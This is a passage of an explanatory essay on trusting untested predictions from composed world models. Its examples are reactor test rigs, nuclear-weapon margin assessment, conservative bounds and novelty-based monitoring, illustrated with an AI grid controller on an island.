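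The Semiscale test rig had the right volume of coolant for its power, but it was tall and thin. Its length was 24.1 times its diameter, compared with 4.53 times in LOFT and about 3 times in a typical reactor. This shape gave it over five times as much hot wall per litre of water as LOFT. In early Semiscale tests, almost all the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core, which raised doubts about whether emergency cooling would work. Research continued until a German facility ran the experiment at full size, and engineers then recognised that the design of the rigs was the problem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that the character of a flow can change at larger sizes in ways that scaling cannot predict.

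Semiscale made the emergency system look worse than it was. In another case, the computer program's prediction was too optimistic. Engineers wanted to know whether they could restore cooling during a long power failure by injecting cold water into an empty, hot steam generator, the part of the plant where water from the reactor gives up its heat. The program predicted that the injected water would soon collect at the bottom and restart the circulation. When researchers tried this in the 1980s on LOBI, a test rig in Italy, the hot walls turned some of the water into steam, which held back the rest for a few minutes. The simulated core became so hot that the rig's power shut off automatically.

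The test exposed an interaction that the program could not reproduce. But the width of the gap affects how strongly steam holds back water, so nobody knew whether a full-size steam generator would behave like the rig. The 2017 report calls this an open concern because existing plants already relied on such injections in their emergency procedures.

A rig can also be too small for an interaction to occur in it. A real steam generator has more than 4,000 tubes. When the coolant circulates without pumps, it can flow backwards through some tubes while flowing forwards through most. By the report's estimate, a rig needs close to ten tubes per steam generator to reproduce this, and a rig with a single tube would never show it.

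To check a scaling argument, engineers repeat the same accident on rigs of different sizes. Five rigs with between 1/712 and 1/48 of a plant's volume gave similar overall results for a small leak. *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (Mascari, 2024) also reports that the accuracy of system codes may not depend on the size of the experiment. If so, engineers can apply the error measured on rigs to the plant. This is good evidence, but the largest rig has only 15 times the volume of the smallest, and the plant has 48 times the volume of the largest. Engineers still have to assume that no new process becomes important between the largest rig and the plant.

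Engineers can also look for distortions by simulating the rig at other sizes. *Full scope scaling analysis and recommendations for PWR SGTR scenarios* did this for a test of a ruptured steam generator tube and traced the main distortion to a ratio the rig had not preserved. But these simulations rely on the kind of program the rigs are meant to validate, and they can't reveal a process the program leaves out.

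### Reasoning through trusted laws

A prediction can also be trustworthy because of the laws behind it. If the island loses P megawatts of supply, the energy comes out of its rotating machines, and the frequency f at first falls at a rate of

f·P / (2E)

where E is the energy stored in the rotation. With 500 megajoules stored, a loss of 10 megawatts lowers the frequency by 0.5 hertz per second and a loss of 40 megawatts by 2 hertz per second. The utility can trust the second figure even if it has never lost 40 megawatts, because it follows from the conservation of energy.

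What happens next depends on less reliable modules, such as the one for the plant's response. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to make predictions from models that combine trusted laws with doubtful "embedded models". The whole model can be used beyond the conditions it was tested in, as long as each embedded model stays within the conditions that it was tested in. The modeller can check this by looking at the values that reach each module. For example, if a loss of 40 megawatts sent the plant module a frequency of 48.95 hertz, and the manufacturer had tested the plant only between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, the prediction would fail the check.

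Oliver and his co-authors also move the error term from the model's output into the doubtful embedded model. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term corrects a measured output, so it contains no information about unmeasured outputs. When the term is inside the embedded model, measurements of one output inform it, and it then affects the uncertainty of every other output.

They demonstrated the method on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper. The trusted law was Newton's second law. The modeller had slightly noisy readings of the position of weights with masses of 1 and 2, and wanted to predict the maximum speed of a weight with a mass of 5. In the simulated world, the fluid in the damper warmed up as the weight moved, which changed the damping, but the model assumed constant damping. The researchers considered three states of knowledge:

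- The modeller believes that the damping really is constant. The fitted curve looks good, but some readings are so far from the predictions that they get a credibility score of about one in a million or less. The model fails.
- The modeller knows that the damping is not constant but doesn't know why. She can cover the readings by letting the damping vary at random, but she can't tell whether a heavier weight would need more variation or less. She therefore can't justify a prediction.
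- The modeller has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the fluid should warm up less and the damping should vary less. The variation needed for a mass of 1 should therefore be more than enough for a mass of 5.

The last modeller could test part of her explanation. When the researchers fitted the model to the mass of 2 alone, the required variation in damping dropped by nearly 44 percent, as she would expect. The true maximum speed for the mass of 5 was then well within the predicted range.

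The second and third modellers had the same equations and readings, but only one of them could extrapolate, because that one had an explanation of the error. The explanation is also the weak point, because it had passed only one test, a comparison between two masses in a world that the researchers had designed themselves. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that some other phenomenon could have made it wrong.

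They acknowledge that their method can't detect "unknown unknowns", meaning unrecognised phenomena that affect the prediction but not the available measurements. In such cases, it also can't show that the tests were inadequate. They therefore consider experiments on the complete system especially valuable, although these are usually few and hard to control.

### Nuclear weapons without full tests

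The most consequential use of such reasoning is probably the assessment of American nuclear weapons. The United States stopped testing them in 1992, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. GAO more recently reported that the country still maintains and modernises its weapons without relying on nuclear explosive tests. The moratorium rules out direct experimental verification (Eardley, 2005), but the directors of three national laboratories must still state every year whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether testing needs to resume.

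Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). A weapon works in stages, and QMU defines a "gate" wherever some quantity has to reach a threshold for the weapon to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage should release 13 units of energy and the second needs 10 to ignite. The margin M is the difference, 3. If the first stage might release 1 unit less than expected and the second might need 1 more, the total uncertainty U is 2. The ratio M/U is then 1.5. Any ratio above 1 means the lowest credible output exceeds the highest credible threshold.

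The figures come from simulations, past nuclear tests, experiments without nuclear explosions and expert judgement. The simulation programs have four adjustable settings, or "knobs", which stand in for physics nobody understands in detail. Developers set them to match the old tests, so a match may hide errors that cancel each other out, as with tuned climate models.

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the method at the request of Congress. In *Use of the QMU Methodology*, it calls QMU "a sound and valuable framework" but lists serious gaps:

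- The programs model some phenomena crudely and others not at all, possibly including some that nobody has recognised as important.
- The list of gates is incomplete. If a failure point isn't on the list, nobody calculates a margin for it.
- Designers simulate the first and second stages separately. Variations calculated in the first simulation don't enter the second unless a designer passes them on.
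- However many experiments the laboratories have compared with their simulations, it isn't clear how accurate a simulation will be for an experiment that nobody has done. Judging whether the new case is close enough to the old ones depends heavily on experts.

Separate simulations of the two stages can both be accurate and still miss a problem at the interface between them. This can happen if high output from the first stage usually comes with another change that makes the second stage harder to ignite. The committee suggests sampling uncertain inputs once and following their effects through the complete weapon.

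The last criticism applies to any untested prediction. According to the National Research Council, the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if its design were "close" enough to tested ones, but they still had to find ways to quantify closeness. For a composed world model, a measure of closeness would have to account for how the modules affect one another, since two islands with identical turbines can have very different feedback loops.

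The committee also warns that "90 percent" can mean two things. In one hypothetical case, 90 percent of the devices work and 10 percent fail because of manufacturing variations, so using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. In the other, the devices are identical and the experts are 90 percent confident in the physics behind all of them. If the physics is wrong, they all fail, so a second device doesn't help. An unknown coupling in a world model resembles the second case, because every controller that a verifier approves with that model has the same flaw.

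QMU also assumes that experts can recognise when a new case resembles the old ones. That judgement comes from experience, and designers told the committee that fewer people will have that experience without continued support. The National Research Council also says that QMU should not be seen as the only justification for the annual assessments.

### Models wide enough to contain the truth

When engineers can't predict a part's behaviour accurately, they can use a range that should contain it, as in reachset-conformant models and assume-guarantee contracts. Together, the parts' ranges bound what the whole system can do.

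The weapons laboratories also reason this way when they add the two uncertainties at a gate. They assume the output is as low as it could be and the threshold as high as it could be. This requires no probabilities, which is useful when the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Because their estimated ranges may be too narrow, the laboratories look for a ratio well above 1.

However, the bound can become too loose to use. Suppose a television final is about to end on the island, and the AI controller has to order extra power for the surge in demand. The demand module predicts a surge of 40 megawatts. The plant module predicts that the plant will deliver exactly what the controller orders, and the grid module predicts a change of 0.03 hertz for each megawatt of mismatch. The frequency must stay within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz.

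The developers now widen all three predictions by the same fraction w in both directions. A verifier permits an order of x megawatts only if the frequency stays within its limits in both of the worst cases:

0.03·(1 + w)·[40·(1 + w) − x·(1 − w)] ≤ 0.5

0.03·(1 + w)·[x·(1 + w) − 40·(1 − w)] ≤ 0.5

The upper line covers a large surge met by too little power, and the lower line covers a small surge met by too much.

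| Each module's range widened by | Orders the verifier permits (whole megawatts) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24 to 56 |
| 5% | 28 to 51 |
| 10% | 33 to 46 |
| 15% | 38 to 42 |
| 20% | None |

At 20 percent, the verifier rejects every order and also rejects doing nothing, which would lower the frequency by 1.2 hertz even if all three modules were exactly right. The surge still happens, so the controller has to either break its rules or hand over to a system that nobody has proved safe. Yet if the three errors were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, an order of 40 megawatts would break the limit only about once in 400 surges.

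More modules make the problem worse. Suppose the errors of 20 modules add up, and each error can be up to 1 megawatt in either direction. The worst case is 20 megawatts, but if the errors are independent and evenly spread over that range, their sum stays within about 5 megawatts 95 percent of the time. A verifier that uses the smaller figure permits more actions, but its guarantee depends on the errors being independent. That assumption is hard to defend when one storm affects all 20 modules.

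Developers can get a tighter bound by fitting the ranges to records of the whole system, as Lützow and colleagues found with their car brake. But such records come mostly from ordinary conditions. In rare conditions, developers have only the wide ranges of the separate modules, so the bound is loosest where identifying safe actions matters most for control. Oliver and colleagues note more generally that a credible prediction can still be too uncertain to inform the decision.

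### Staying inside the tested range

If a model is reliable only in familiar conditions, another option is to keep the system in those conditions and raise an alarm when it leaves them. Software can do this before an action, by checking whether the predicted result looks familiar, or afterwards, by comparing the prediction with what happened.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, tested the first method on simulated robot arms. They started with the learned world model DINO-WM and trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, on the same camera images. This network compresses each state and reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they used the reconstruction error as a measure of novelty. Their planner minimised

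distance from the goal + w · (sum of the novelty of all predicted states)

The arms had to push small particles into position, move a rope and rearrange a piece of cloth. The researchers deliberately used little training data so that the world model would be imperfect. The table shows how far the material ended up from its goal, averaged over five scenes per task. Lower figures are better, and the w = 0 column gives the results for the original method.

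| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Avoiding novelty helped with rope and cloth at every weight tried. With particles, the best weight reduced the distance by only 7 percent, and the smallest weight increased it. The main results use the best weight for each task, 0.125 for rope and 0.25 for the others. Those results probably overstate the benefit, because each task had only five scenes and the researchers report no separate scenes for choosing the weight. Too much weight on avoiding novelty also draws the planner away from its goal, and the researchers acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states even when they are harmless.

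A more serious weakness for safety is that the detector examines the state that the world model predicts, so it finds nothing unusual when the model wrongly predicts a familiar state. Nam and colleagues describe an extreme case, a predictor that ignores the chosen action and always predicts the result of the expert's action. All its predictions look familiar, even for actions that would cause an accident.

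Comparing predictions with observations afterwards avoids this weakness. Ammann includes such run-time monitoring in the ARIA programme as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection. It belongs to the part of the programme on how people direct and audit the work of AI agents, and is meant to reveal possible dangers as they emerge.

An alarm helps only if it leaves time for a safe response. Suppose an unknown coupling on the island pulls the frequency away from its predicted value of 50 hertz. The gap starts at 0.01 hertz and grows by 50% every second, and the solar panels disconnect when it reaches 0.5 hertz. The meter takes one reading per second, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 hertz. The table shows how the alarm threshold affects the number of false alarms and the time left to respond.

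| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Time left before the panels disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 Hz | About 3,900 a day | 6.2 seconds |
| 0.08 Hz | 5 or 6 a day | 4.5 seconds |
| 0.10 Hz | 1 in 20 days | 4.0 seconds |
| 0.12 Hz | 1 in 16 years | 3.5 seconds |

All of these warnings come early enough for a battery that reacts within a second, but too late for an operator who needs a minute. A wider safety margin adds little time when a deviation grows this way. If the panels stayed connected until the gap reached 1 hertz, the island would gain only 1.7 seconds.

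Some failures give no warning in the variable being monitored. If the town's cooling-water pump stops, the frequency can match the prediction until the overheated turbine shuts down and its power disappears at once. A monitor that also compared the turbine's temperature with a prediction could give the alarm minutes earlier. Somebody would first have to install a thermometer and model the temperature, but they wouldn't have to know about the pump.

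New combinations of familiar values are also hard to notice. On the island, demand is usually high when the weather is cold. Suppose the correlation between demand and temperature is −0.95, and one evening both are 1.5 standard deviations above average. Each value is that high on about one evening in fifteen, so a monitor that checks them separately would not flag either. Together they are about 9.5 standard deviations from the usual pattern, so a monitor that checks the pair would flag it immediately.

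But the designer has to decide which values to check together. A model of 20 modules with five regimes each has about 9.5·10¹³ complete combinations, and a century of readings taken every second could include at most 0.003 percent of them. A detector that raised an alarm for every unrecorded combination would raise many for harmless ones. Avoiding those alarms requires information about which variables affect one another, and an unknown coupling is a gap in that information. Learned detectors such as Jing and Boularias's examine the state as a whole, so they may flag an odd combination that the designer didn't specify, but this isn't reliable.

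### Which kinds of support can reveal an unknown coupling?

The town's cooling-water pump, which the island's model leaves out, makes a useful test case.

| Support | Main added assumption | Could it reveal the pump? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of parts and small copies | The same processes dominate at full size | Yes, if the copy includes the pump and its power supply |
| Trusted laws | The laws apply, and every module stays within its own tested range | Only if measurements show a mismatch that the laws cannot explain |
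| Conservative ranges | Every range is wide enough, and the list of connections is complete | No |
| Monitoring and novelty detection | The monitored values show the danger while a safe response is still available | Yes, but probably only during a power cut |

A small copy can reveal a coupling before it does any harm, as the LOBI rig did with steam and falling water. The experimenters had to build the parts that produced the interaction, even if they didn't know about the interaction itself. Reactor engineers copy a closed cooling system whose main parts they know. Someone building a small copy of the island would probably connect the cooling pump to the laboratory's own power supply, so the copy would lack the coupling.

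Trusted laws can sometimes show that something is missing without showing what it is. In the confusion over "delivered power", 6 megawatts left the generator and never reached the cables. Meters at both ends would have exposed the error, because energy is conserved. But if the pump never stopped during the measurements, the energy balance is correct and doesn't reveal the danger of the pump stopping.

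Conservative ranges may conceal a coupling. If the developers allow the 40-megawatt surge to vary by 20 percent, 8 megawatts of solar panels could disconnect without taking demand outside its range. The proof would cover that evening, so nobody would have a reason to look for the connection missing from the model. On another evening, the same coupling might disconnect 15 megawatts and take demand outside the range.

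Monitoring depends least on anyone's list of causes, because it compares the model with the real island, which contains every coupling, including those nobody has thought of. However, it can't reveal a coupling that hasn't yet had an effect. The utility could start by letting the AI controller handle only small changes, with the old controller ready to take over. It could then investigate every mismatch between the model and the island before giving the new controller more control. This would expose couplings whose effects grow gradually, but it wouldn't reveal one that depends on a pump either running or not until the town's first power cut.
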